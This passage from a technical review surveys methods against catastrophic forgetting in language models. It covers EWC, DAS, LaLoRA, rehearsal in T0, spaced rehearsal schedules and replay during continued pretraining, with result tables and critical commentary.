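They then trained the models on clinical notes as well. After both stages, the general average was 80.1 without protection and 85.1 with EWC. EWC also gave the best score on the clinical task, 85.3 against 84.7. A simpler method, which reduced the learning rate by a factor of 2.6 at each layer from the top of the network down, preserved general ability even better. Over 14 layers, this made the lowest layer's learning rate about 250,000 times smaller than the highest layer's. The general average was 88.0, slightly above the original model's, but the clinical score was only 82.7, compared with 81.1 before any medical training. Slowing most of the network this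 much evidently also prevented much of the medical learning.

### Over-constraint

The L2 result for RoBERTa is a more extreme case of the same problem. The general scores did not change, so L2 would rank first if only forgetting were measured. But MedNLI accuracy was 80.4%, slightly lower than with no medical training. Rongali and colleagues call this over-constraint, meaning the penalty is so strong that the model cannot change enough to learn the new domain.

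EWC and L2 reduced the gain from medical training most for DistilBERT. Plain medical training raised its MedNLI accuracy from 76.1% to 78.3%, but accuracy was only 76.3% with EWC and 75.8% with L2. Rehearsal and GEM, which don't limit how far the weights may move, kept the whole gain. Rongali and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's size. A small network has fewer unimportant weights, so a penalty on the important ones leaves less room for new learning. This is plausible, but each method used the same $\lambda$ for all three models, and the same value can constrain one model more than another, so a weaker penalty might have suited DistilBERT.

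EWC also slowed learning in BERT's final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into word probabilities. The importance estimates for this layer were about 100 times higher than those for the transformer layers below, so its weights barely changed, and the loss on medical text fell slowly even if the lower layers were adapting well. Fine-tuning normally replaces the final layer with one made for the task, so the high loss mattered less than it seemed to. The internal representations of the EWC models contained more information about the MedNLI answers than those of the plainly trained models.

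Arumae and Bhatia found that values of $\lambda$ above 1 almost stopped forgetting but gave poor results on biomedical tasks. Removing the importance estimates, so that every weight had an equal penalty, also lowered the biomedical scores. These results support the central idea of EWC but also show how much it depends on a well-chosen $\lambda$.

The same trade-off appears in recent generative models. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught a language model new facts and tested whether it still knew old ones. With the best EWC setting, the model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on the old ones fell from a peak of about 93% to 83% by the end. A stronger penalty raised final accuracy on the old facts to 87%, but the model learned only 44% of the new ones.

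EWC can still compete with newer methods when carefully tuned. In *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026), EWC with one value of $\lambda$ did not differ significantly from a newer method in learning or forgetting. With a value ten times larger, it learned less than unconstrained training. Finding the right value takes several training runs and a reliable test of old abilities, which is difficult when one run lasts weeks.

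### Six domains in turn

Ke and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six domains in sequence: restaurant reviews, computational linguistics papers, AI papers, phone reviews, biomedical papers and camera reviews. They trained on each domain for 2,500 steps, about one pass through its text, and no method could reuse that text later. They compared their own method, DAS, with several existing ones.

DAS works with units, meaning neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the text). To measure a unit's importance, the program multiplies its output by an extra number $g$, which always equals 1 and so changes nothing. It then computes how strongly the loss would respond if $g$ did change:

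$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial g}\right|.$$

For a domain that the model has just learned, $\ell_n$ is the ordinary masked-word loss on a sample of that domain's text.

It is harder to find the units that matter for general knowledge because the original training data are not available. DAS uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. It gives the same text to the original model twice, with different parts switched off, and uses the KL divergence between the two results as the loss in the formula above. If a small change to a unit would greatly alter this divergence, the model's stability depends on that unit, so DAS treats it as important for general knowledge.

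This measurement can use any text. When Ke and colleagues measured the importance of attention heads on text from different domains, the scores were very similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.92 (1 would mean the scores were proportional). This supports the idea that the method detects something about the model as a whole, not just about one kind of text.

The program rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps the highest score each unit has received so far. During training on the next domain, it reduces the gradient for each unit's weights accordingly:

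$$\hat\nabla = (1-I)\,\nabla.$$

A unit with an importance of 0.9 receives a tenth of its normal gradient, and a unit with an importance of 0.1 receives nine tenths. Ke and colleagues call this soft-masking because it slows changes to important units without ruling them out. The masking affects only the updates. All units work normally when the model processes text, so it can use what it learned from earlier domains.

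DAS also adds a contrastive loss, which makes some representations more alike and others less alike. The program computes three representations of each text: $o$, from the full network; $o^+$, from the full network with different dropout; and $o^{\mathrm{prev}}$, in which it multiplies each unit's output by its importance, so that mostly earlier knowledge remains. For a batch of $N$ texts the loss is

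$$\ell_{\mathrm{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(o_n,\,o_n^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{s(o_n,\,o_j^{+})/\tau}+e^{s(o_n,\,o_j^{\mathrm{prev}})/\tau}\right)},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.05. The loss falls when the two full representations of a text are alike and differ from the representations of earlier knowledge. Since soft-masking protects the important units, most of this pressure falls on the others, which learn features that add to what the model already has. The total training loss is the masked-word loss plus the contrastive loss.

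### What DAS added to plain training

After training the model on the sixth domain, Ke and colleagues fine-tuned it on a classification task from each domain. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The reported scores are averages over the six tasks and five runs.

| Training | Average macro-F1 | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| No domain training | 73.6 | – |
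| A separate specialist for each domain | 76.4 | – |
| All domains at once | 77.3 | – |
| Six domains in turn, plain | 76.4 | 1.1 |
| Six domains in turn, EWC | 74.8 | 0.0 |
| Six domains in turn, HAT | 66.8 | −0.1 |
| Six domains in turn, DAS | 77.9 | −1.1 |

Plain sequential training forgot only about one point and matched six separate specialist models on average, so there was little loss for a protective method to prevent. EWC removed the forgetting but also most of the benefit of domain training, which made it worse than using no protection. HAT, which reserves parts of the network for particular domains, did even worse. Its forgetting rate was negative because it had learned so little that there was hardly anything to forget.

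DAS was the only sequential method to beat plain training on average, by 1.5 points, though each method's average score varied by about one point between runs. Stronger evidence for the gain is that DAS also came out ahead in all five domain orders tested, by between 0.4 and 2.0 points. Most of its advantage over the original RoBERTa came from two tasks, on AI papers and camera reviews, where scores rose by more than nine points. On restaurant reviews and biomedical papers, the gain was about half a point.

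Ke and colleagues also removed parts of DAS to see which mattered. Without the contrastive loss, the average score was 76.5, almost the same as after plain training, although the forgetting rate was still negative. Without soft-masking, the average was 77.2. Protecting old units therefore reduced forgetting, but the higher scores depended more on the contrastive loss.

The optimiser may have weakened the effect of the masks. Ke and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. If a mask shrinks a gradient by a constant factor before that division, the division largely cancels the reduction.

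The experiment measured every score after fresh fine-tuning, which can hide spurious forgetting. The tests covered only the six domains, three of reviews and three of academic papers, so related text recurred during the sequence. No task measured general ability, where Rongali and colleagues found a loss of more than five points even after fine-tuning.

### Longer sequences and generative models

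Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, measured forgetting without fine-tuning on tasks. They trained four sizes of GPT-2 on 159 domains in turn, using no method to prevent forgetting. The domains were Wikipedia topics and fields of academic research, with 6.6 billion tokens in total. After each domain, they measured the model's perplexity on separate test text.

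They trained the model on the domains in two orders. In the similar order, each domain was followed by a closely related one, so the model saw all the Wikipedia topics before the research papers. In the random order, it switched between the two kinds of text unpredictably. The table gives average perplexity across all domains (lower is better).

| GPT-2 parameters | Before training | Similar order, just after each domain | Similar order, at the end | Random order, just after each domain | Random order, at the end |
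|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 27.9 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 21.0 | 22.5 |
| 345 million | 21.5 | 16.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| 774 million | 18.9 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 15.1 | 17.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.4 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 15.2 |

In the similar order, the smallest model's average score improved from 27.9 to 19.5 when measured on each domain as the model learned it. By the end of the sequence the average had risen back to 27.5, so the model had lost almost all of its gain. In the random order it ended at 22.5 and kept most of the gain. The largest model forgot less in the similar order, where its average rose from 12.3 to 15.3. But larger models did not always forget less, as the 774-million-parameter model forgot more in that order than the 345-million-parameter model.

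Ordering the domains by similarity made each new one easier to learn, because the model had just trained on something close to it. But this order ended with a long run of research papers, which hurt performance on Wikipedia topics because nothing in that run refreshed them. When Yıldız and colleagues put the research papers first, performance on those papers suffered instead. In the random order, related text kept coming back, which probably worked as accidental replay. They shuffled the domains only once, so another shuffle might have given different figures.

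Even in the random order, forgetting was worse in the later part of the sequence. Yıldız and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was running out of capacity for new material. The six domains in the DAS experiment would be too few to detect such an effect.

Particular skills also changed in ways the averages don't show. The 345-million-parameter model became worse at arithmetic while it trained on Wikipedia and mostly recovered on research papers. Its general knowledge changed in the opposite direction. RoBERTa showed little or no forgetting on the same domains. This fits the results of Ke and colleagues, but RoBERTa's original training data included Wikipedia, which makes the comparison with GPT-2 less reliable.

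### Importance-weighted penalties on LoRA weights

To make EWC practical for large models, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, applied the penalty only to LoRA weights. They call the method LaLoRA. LoRA's correction to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

$A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The program estimates the importance of each number in $A$ and $B$ from squared gradients on old data, as in EWC. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for moving the important numbers away from their starting values.

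Llama's training data are not public, so the team substituted three sets of commonsense and science questions, and one small batch from each was enough. They then fine-tuned two Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured forgetting by accuracy on the same three sets of questions, without further fine-tuning.

| Model and method | Old questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
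| Llama 3.2 3B, plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, strong L2 penalty | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weaker L2 penalty | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LaLoRA, $\lambda$ = 1,000 | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain LoRA | 61.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best L2 penalty for mathematics | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LaLoRA, $\lambda$ = 5,000 | 70.6% | 40.9% |

With the smaller model, LaLoRA scored four points higher than plain LoRA on the old questions and less than one point lower in mathematics, which is within the variation between runs. A strong L2 penalty protected the old answers equally well but lowered the mathematics score by more than six points. With the larger model, LaLoRA improved both scores. One likely reason is that plain LoRA had begun to overfit during 15 passes over the mathematics problems, and LaLoRA's penalty limited this.

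LaLoRA was also much less sensitive to $\lambda$ than EWC was in the earlier experiments. With $\lambda$ between 10 and 100,000, the smaller model's mathematics score stayed between 24.0% and 25.8%, while accuracy on the old questions rose from 63.5% to 65.7%. The penalty added 0.006 seconds to a training step of about 0.8 seconds.

In practice, LaLoRA penalises only changes to $B$ and leaves $A$ free. Because $B$ starts at zero, a small change to $A$ initially has no effect on the model's output, so the importance estimate for every number in $A$ is exactly zero. The team reports 2,752,512 LoRA weights with zero importance in the smaller model, which equals the number of weights in all its $A$ matrices. The L2 penalty in the comparison covered both matrices, so part of LaLoRA's advantage may come from leaving $A$ free rather than from ranking the weights by importance. A test with an equal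 penalty on every number in $B$ would distinguish the two explanations.

The team also used the same kinds of question to estimate importance and to measure forgetting, which favours the method. In a fairer test, they estimated importance from only one of the three question sets. Forgetting still decreased on the other two when that set was WinoGrande or ARC. All three sets consist of short questions with fixed answers, so the tests do not cover conversation, long documents or safety training.

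LaLoRA's experiments involved one new task at a time. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) describes a version for sequences of tasks. This version adds each task's importance estimates to a running total, so storage does not grow with the number of tasks. Its reported tests include image classification with vision transformers.

*GAIN* (2026) applied EWC to the LoRA weights of GPT-2 Large over a series of domains. With the penalty weight $\lambda$ at 1,000, the model improved by 24.1% in the domains it was learning and showed forgetting of 3.3%. At 100,000, it improved by only 14.7%, but forgetting was −11.7%, which means that later training had helped with earlier domains. At 10,000, it improved by 21.5%, with forgetting of −5.3%. The moderate penalty thus removed the forgetting while reducing learning only slightly, which EWC had not managed for RoBERTa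 in the six-domain experiment.

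## An instruction-tuned model taught eight new tasks in turn

Most of the methods tried on RoBERTa restrict how a model's weights can change. Rehearsal lets the weights change freely but needs old data. In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (2022), Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan tested how few old examples rehearsal needs. Their model generates text and follows instructions, so they could test its old abilities directly, without first fine-tuning it again, a step that may have hidden some of RoBERTa's losses.

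### T0 and the new tasks

The experiment started with T0, a version of the T5 language model instruction-tuned on 50 datasets for tasks including question answering, classification and summarisation. T0's developers held out 12 other datasets, covering four kinds of task that T0 never trained on, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to. T0 attempts these tasks zero-shot, which means from an instruction alone.

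Scialom and colleagues then taught T0 eight tasks in turn, nearly all of which involve writing. The model learned to simplify text, write a headline containing a given word, write haiku, answer questions about COVID-19 from memory, write a question that a given text answers, reply with empathy, explain how two sentences are related, and write tweets in the style of a particular celebrity. The training data for task $i$ were

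$$D_i^r = D_i \cup \bigcup_{j<i} r D_j,$$

where $D_i$ is the new dataset and $r$ is the share of each earlier dataset that the model sees again. Each dataset counted as 100,000 examples, so with $r$ at 1% the model saw 1,000 examples from each old one. If that applies to all 50 of T0's original datasets, as the formula implies, there were about 50,000 old examples for every 100,000 new ones. Rehearsing 1% of the old data can therefore mean that a third of the training mixture is old.

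### Scores with and without rehearsal

The comparison without rehearsal covers three tasks (headlines, simplification and haiku), each taught separately. T0 learned each task equally well with no rehearsal, 0.25% rehearsal and 1% rehearsal. Its accuracy on the 12 zero-shot datasets collapsed without rehearsal, was almost stable with 0.25%, and did not change with 1%.

The team then taught T0 all eight tasks with 1% rehearsal. The table gives results for the 11-billion-parameter version. The measures differ between tasks, but higher scores are always better.

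| Task | Measure | Original T0 | Just after learning the task | After all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | SARI, a simplification score | 37.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 |
| Headlines | Required word in the right place (%) | 35.9 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| Haiku | Form, topic and wording | 31.6 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| COVID-19 questions | Similarity to reference answer | 46.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| Writing questions | Similarity to reference question | 59.8 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
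| Empathetic replies | Similarity to reference reply | 49.7 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Explanations | Similarity to reference explanation | 37.2 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Tweets | Style matches the right author (%) | 66.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| T0's 50 original datasets | Word overlap with reference | 54.2 | – | 53.7 |
| 12 zero-shot datasets | Accuracy (%) | 65.6 | – | 64.4 |

The model kept nearly everything, including its zero-shot ability, although the rehearsal data contained no examples of the zero-shot tasks. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter version lost slightly more: its score on the original datasets fell from 49.8 to 47.9. Learning the eight tasks in reverse order led to similar final scores.

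These final scores don't show a temporary loss in the smaller model. After it learned to write questions, its score on one measure of simplification fell from 79.7 to 65.2, below the 70.1 it had scored before learning to simplify. By the end, the score had recovered to 78.0. Scialom and colleagues compare the final results with an "upper bound" for each task, which they define as the score after training on that task alone. But the published upper bounds are identical to the scores measured just after the model learned each task in the sequence. The comparison therefore measures forgetting, but it can't show whether learning the earlier tasks made the later ones harder to learn.

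Stored examples worked much better than generated ones. In a method called LAMOL, the model writes imitations of its old training examples and rehearses those. The smaller T0 started with a zero-shot accuracy of 48.2% and ended with 46.6% when it rehearsed real examples, but only 33.6% with LAMOL. Zheng and colleagues later removed duplicates, badly formatted text and examples that matched no real data from LAMOL's output, and fewer than 20% of the examples remained. Better imitations may solve this problem, since *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text the model generates itself can replace real pretraining data in replay without hurting performance.

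T0 could also combine some of its new skills. Its headline training used only one required word per headline, and it succeeded at this task 77% of the time. It succeeded about half the time with two required words and about 40% of the time with three.

### Pretraining and model size

To find out why so little rehearsal was enough, Scialom and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other starting models: a 3-billion-parameter T5 without instruction tuning, a much smaller T5, and a 3-billion-parameter network with random weights. Both T5 models kept most of what they learned, but the random network did not. The researchers concluded that the ability to learn continually comes from pretraining and does not require instruction tuning or a large model.

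The random network is a poor test of this, however, because it hardly learned the tasks. Its haiku score was 9.6, compared with 63.0 for the pretrained T5 of the same size. A fairer comparison needs two models that learn equally well. Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) made one in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, training a pretrained DistilBERT and a randomly initialised copy on five topic-classification tasks in turn. Both began with about the same accuracy, but the pretrained copy forgot much less of the first task. Pretraining also reduced forgetting in image classifiers. It did not eliminate forgetting, which increased considerably when the team trained pretrained models on a more varied set of 15 language tasks.

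Mehta and colleagues explain the benefit by the shape of the loss around the solution that training finds. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so if later training moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the old loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $H$ contains the curvatures of the loss. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 in one direction. If the curvature in that direction is 100, the loss rises by 0.5, but if the curvature is 1, it rises by only 0.005. Mehta and colleagues found that pretrained models settle in flatter regions, where the same movement does less damage.

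They also tested the explanation by making training look for flat regions. Sharpness-aware minimisation replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell(\theta+\epsilon).$$

This reduced forgetting further. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found the same link between flatness and forgetting in larger language models. The method also helped when combined with other protections.

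Ramasesh and colleagues also argued in 2022 that size protects models, but proposed a different mechanism, in which the internal representations of different tasks become closer to orthogonal (at right angles). The associative memory of Palit and colleagues shows why this would help. When a linear layer learns from an input $k_{\mathrm{new}}$, its output for an old input $k_{\mathrm{old}}$ changes in proportion to the dot product $k_{\mathrm{new}}\cdot k_{\mathrm{old}}$. If the two inputs are orthogonal, the dot product is zero and the old output does not change. A larger model has more dimensions in which to keep tasks apart.

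The evidence on model size is mixed. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), the benefit that Ramasesh and colleagues reported disappears with longer training. The amount of pretraining also seems to matter, because *Forgetting in Language Models* finds that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune.

### Heavy losses without rehearsal

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) taught several models five of the same eight tasks, one after another, with no rehearsal. They tested the models' general ability before and after, using MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), a group of reasoning tests, and reading comprehension questions from English exams. BLOOMZ is an instruction-tuned multilingual model, and Alpaca is an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. The table gives percentage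 scores before the first task and after the fifth.

| Model | MMLU | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 47.4 → 42.0 | 36.8 → 27.3 |
| BLOOMZ 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | 48.3 → 45.0 | 42.7 → 30.1 |
| BLOOMZ 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 56.2 → 47.0 | 48.3 → 31.4 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

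Every model lost ability on every group of tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues concluded that larger models forget more, but their evidence is weak. The average relative drop on MMLU rose from 9.5% for the smallest BLOOMZ to 18.4% for the largest. However, MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and all four BLOOMZ models finished at about that level. The largest dropped most because it started highest. Scores on the reading questions, which also have four options, stayed above chance. On those, the smallest BLOOMZ lost 81% of its advantage over guessing and the largest lost 66%, which suggests, if anything, that size slightly reduced forgetting.

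The results for instruction tuning are also mixed. Alpaca and LLaMA started at similar levels, but Alpaca kept far more of its general ability. Adding 10,000 general instruction examples to the training data also helped LLaMA, whose score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30.0% instead of to 26.8%. But BLOOMZ, which started well ahead of its untuned version, BLOOM, finished only one or two points ahead.

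Rehearsal is the most obvious reason T0 did so much better. The tasks were largely the same. T0's architecture doesn't explain the difference, because mT0, a multilingual model of the same type, lost more than BLOOMZ at about 3 billion parameters. But the tests of general ability differed, and *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that forgetting depends heavily on the model.

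### Lost abilities that training can bring back

A low score after training on new tasks does not show whether the model has lost an ability or stopped using it. Sometimes the test causes the low score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes 12 models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, all of which scored about three points lower on commonsense questions. The drop came from the way the test elicited the answers, although it looked like forgetting.

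In other experiments, researchers tried to restore the lost ability. Kotha and colleagues did this in 2024 by changing only the prompt. Because the weights stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the ability had survived. Zheng and colleagues used more training, which recovered all but about four points of the lost accuracy in their experiment with invented biographies, and almost all of Llama 2's safety score.

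Zheng and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could have prevented the loss of accuracy on the biographies. With every method in the table, the model learned the new questions almost perfectly, so the methods differ only in how well the model still answered the old ones.

| Training on the new people | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% |
| EWC | 13.5% |
| Generated rehearsal (LAMOL) | 18.9% |
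| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% |
| Rehearsal with 20% of old data | 76.9% |
| Rehearsal with 50% of old data | 80.6% |

EWC failed partly because its importance estimates did not identify the lowest layers, where the harmful changes began and then built up through the network. Freezing those layers helped and required no old data, but rehearsal helped much more. The right number of layers to freeze depends on how much the model has to learn. In the safety experiment, freezing six layers lowered the rate at which harmful requests succeeded from 99.8% to 1.2%. When a model learned a series of corrected facts, its success rate was 62.5% without freezing, 70.9% with one layer frozen after the first batch, and 51.5% with six frozen throughout.

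Palit and colleagues recovered old facts by editing a model's weights directly. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, which suppressed its recall of old ones. They then split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions and removed the largest one. This restored most of the old facts, including some that further training never brought back. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit also removed some of the new facts, so it is more useful for diagnosing forgetting than for fixing it.

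A model may still lose an ability it has only stopped using if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French long before step 100, but its internal representations still distinguished real French sentences from shuffled ones until about that step, when this ability began to fade too. If the team reintroduced French text before then, the model recovered its French immediately. If they did so later, it relearned French much more slowly. They found the same two stages with English and Turkish, and in a transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where the second stage began orders of magnitude later than the first.

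The two stages respond differently to the learning rate $\eta$. With the Adam optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly $\eta$. While the new data push consistently in one direction, the weight travels about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. Once the model has adapted, the remaining pushes are mostly random and partly cancel out, so the weight drifts only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The times needed to travel a distance $d$ are therefore

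$$t_{\mathrm{behaviour}} \sim \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\mathrm{representation}} \sim \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

If a developer divides the learning rate by ten, the model takes ten times as many steps to change its behaviour but a hundred times as many to lose the underlying representation. Experiments on the artificial grammar at three learning rates matched this prediction. An L2 penalty towards the pretrained weights also delayed or prevented the slow loss, while strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, made it come sooner.

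The grammar experiment only removed material and taught the model nothing new. The results might not carry over fully to large models. Two code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar separation only in some cases. The team did not test reinforcement learning.

### Deciding when to rehearse

Scialom and colleagues mixed in old examples throughout training. Two methods from 2026 instead concentrate rehearsal at particular moments, using an idea from research on human memory: people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and each review slows the forgetting, so reviews can become less frequent.

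Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, give every stored example $i$ a memory strength $m_i$, which starts at 1 and decays:

$$m_{i,t+1} = m_{i,t}\,e^{-h_{i,t}}, \qquad h_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_i + \gamma\,\phi(\ell_{i,t})}{S_{i,t}}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the base decay rate, $\gamma\,\phi(\ell_{i,t})$ speeds up decay for examples with a high loss, and $S_{i,t}$ is the example's stability. Rehearsing an example resets its strength to 1 and increases its stability, so it fades more slowly afterwards. For each rehearsal, the program chooses examples with probability proportional to $m_i^{-\zeta}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, an example with a strength of 0.4 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with a strength of 0.8. During training, the gaps between rehearsals grow and the share of old examples in each rehearsal shrinks.

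When models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were trained with LoRA on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics, those using MSSR scored 1.4 to 1.7 points higher on average than those using rehearsal at fixed intervals. MSSR's lead was larger in a sequence of 11 tasks. With MSSR, Qwen2.5-7B finished that sequence with 74.8% on school mathematics, compared with 70.6% with fixed rehearsal and 54.0% with no rehearsal. On ARC, a set of science questions, it scored 56.9% with MSSR, 43.2% with fixed rehearsal and 38.5% with none. Most of the gain on school mathematics therefore came from rehearsing at all, while most of the gain on ARC came from MSSR's timing and selection. MSSR took about 5% longer to run than fixed rehearsal.

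Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, object to measuring time in training steps, because a step can change a model a lot or hardly at all. They add up the distance the trainable weights have moved since the current task began:

$$\tau_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}\rVert_2.$$

The distance the weights move in the first 24 steps counts as one "day", and the model rehearses after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 such days. If that distance is 0.5, the first four rehearsals come at total distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5. The seventh day came between about step 140 and step 180, depending on the task. During rehearsal, FOREVER also applies an L2 penalty that pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when the weights have been changing fast.

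Each task had 1,000 training examples, and the program stored 20 (2%) of them. The table gives the average final score, followed by the forgetting rate, for Qwen3-0.6B on three sequences of tasks.

| Method | Five classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks | 15 generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.2 / 12.6 | 36.0 / 17.5 | 8.2 / 27.4 |
| Fixed-interval rehearsal | 65.1 / 9.2 | 64.5 / 10.9 | 34.7 / 14.5 |
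| FOREVER | 72.9 / 4.7 | 69.4 / 5.0 | 42.1 / 2.9 |
| All tasks at once | 77.4 / – | 77.8 / – | 48.2 / – |

FOREVER scored between five and eight points higher than fixed-interval rehearsal, but well below a model trained on all the tasks together. It also beat the other continual methods on the generation tasks with models of 4, 8 and 13 billion parameters. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 50.6, against 49.0 for another method inspired by human memory.

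Only part of this gain comes from the timing. In one order of the generation tasks, FOREVER scored 42.5, compared with 40.9 for evenly spaced rehearsals with the same amount of old data and 39.9 for its own schedule without the L2 penalty. Replacing the intervals from human memory research with doubling ones (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days) gave 42.3 and slightly less forgetting, so the exact intervals hardly mattered. Running the schedule backwards, with the longest gaps first, lowered the score to 37.2. Counting days in training steps instead of distance moved gave 41.3, so the new measure of time added about one point.

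## A 10-billion-parameter model updated with old data mixed in

T0 learned each new task from about 100,000 examples. A developer updating a model with recent web text has hundreds of billions of new tokens, and training on that much text can make the model forget far more. Developers have often avoided this problem by training a new model from scratch on the old and new data combined. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) tested whether continued pretraining could produce an equally good model with less compute.

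The researchers first trained models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed English corpus from 2020. They then updated both models on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English corpus drawn from many of the same sources. In a separate update, they trained only the smaller Pile-trained model on 200 billion tokens of German web text. For comparison, they also trained models from random weights on the old and new data together.

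### Raising the learning rate again

The learning rate $\eta$, or step size, normally changes during pretraining. It rises quickly at the start and then falls slowly, so the model takes large steps while it has much to learn and small ones as it settles. In these experiments it fell from $\eta_{\max}=3\times10^{-4}$ to $\eta_{\min}=3\times10^{-5}$ along a cosine curve:

$$\eta(s)=\eta_{\min}+\frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos \pi s\right),$$

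where $s$ is the fraction of the decay completed. Halfway through, the rate is $1.65\times10^{-4}$.

At the end of pretraining, the learning rate is so low that each step moves the weights only about a tenth as far as at the peak. If training continues at that rate, the model needs many more steps to absorb a new corpus. In the German update, a model held at the low rate forgot the least but also learned the least. Holding the rate at its old maximum also worked poorly, because the model never took the small steps it needs to converge. The models learned most when the rate rose again (re-warming) and then fell again (re-decaying).

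To update a model this way, the program loads the old weights and resets the optimiser's running averages, since public releases may not include them. It raises the learning rate steadily from zero to the old maximum over the first 1% of the training steps, then lowers it along the cosine curve, reaching the old minimum when the planned training ends. Whether the warm-up lasted 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the steps made little difference after 50 billion tokens, but skipping it caused a temporary spike in the loss. Both learning and forgetting increased with the maximum rate.

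Some of the forgetting comes from the re-warming itself. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed a model and continued training it on the Pile, its loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1, even though the kind of text had not changed. With the same schedule on SlimPajama, the Pile loss rose by up to 0.35. Doubling the maximum learning rate increased these peaks to 0.2 and 0.45. The difference between the two datasets was 0.25 at both learning rates, which suggests that the new data accounted for about that much of the rise and the higher learning rate for the rest. Presumably the large steps moved the weights away from the low-loss point they had reached during the earlier decay.

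### Old text in every batch

Replay counteracts both sources of forgetting by adding the loss on old text to the training loss, as rehearsal did for RoBERTa. At the end of pretraining, the average gradient on the old data is close to zero, so replay has little effect at first. As the weights drift and the loss on old text rises, the gradient of that loss grows and pushes the weights back towards values that also keep it low.

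Ibrahim and colleagues kept the amount of computing fixed, so each replayed token replaced a new one. In the English update, 5% replay meant 15 billion old tokens and 285 billion new ones. The program spread the old text evenly through training, with about 55 old passages in each batch of 1,104.

The table gives the final loss of the 405-million-parameter model on unseen text from each corpus.

| Replay share | English update: Pile | English update: SlimPajama | German update: Pile | German update: German |
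|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.17 | 2.70 | 2.17 | – |
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
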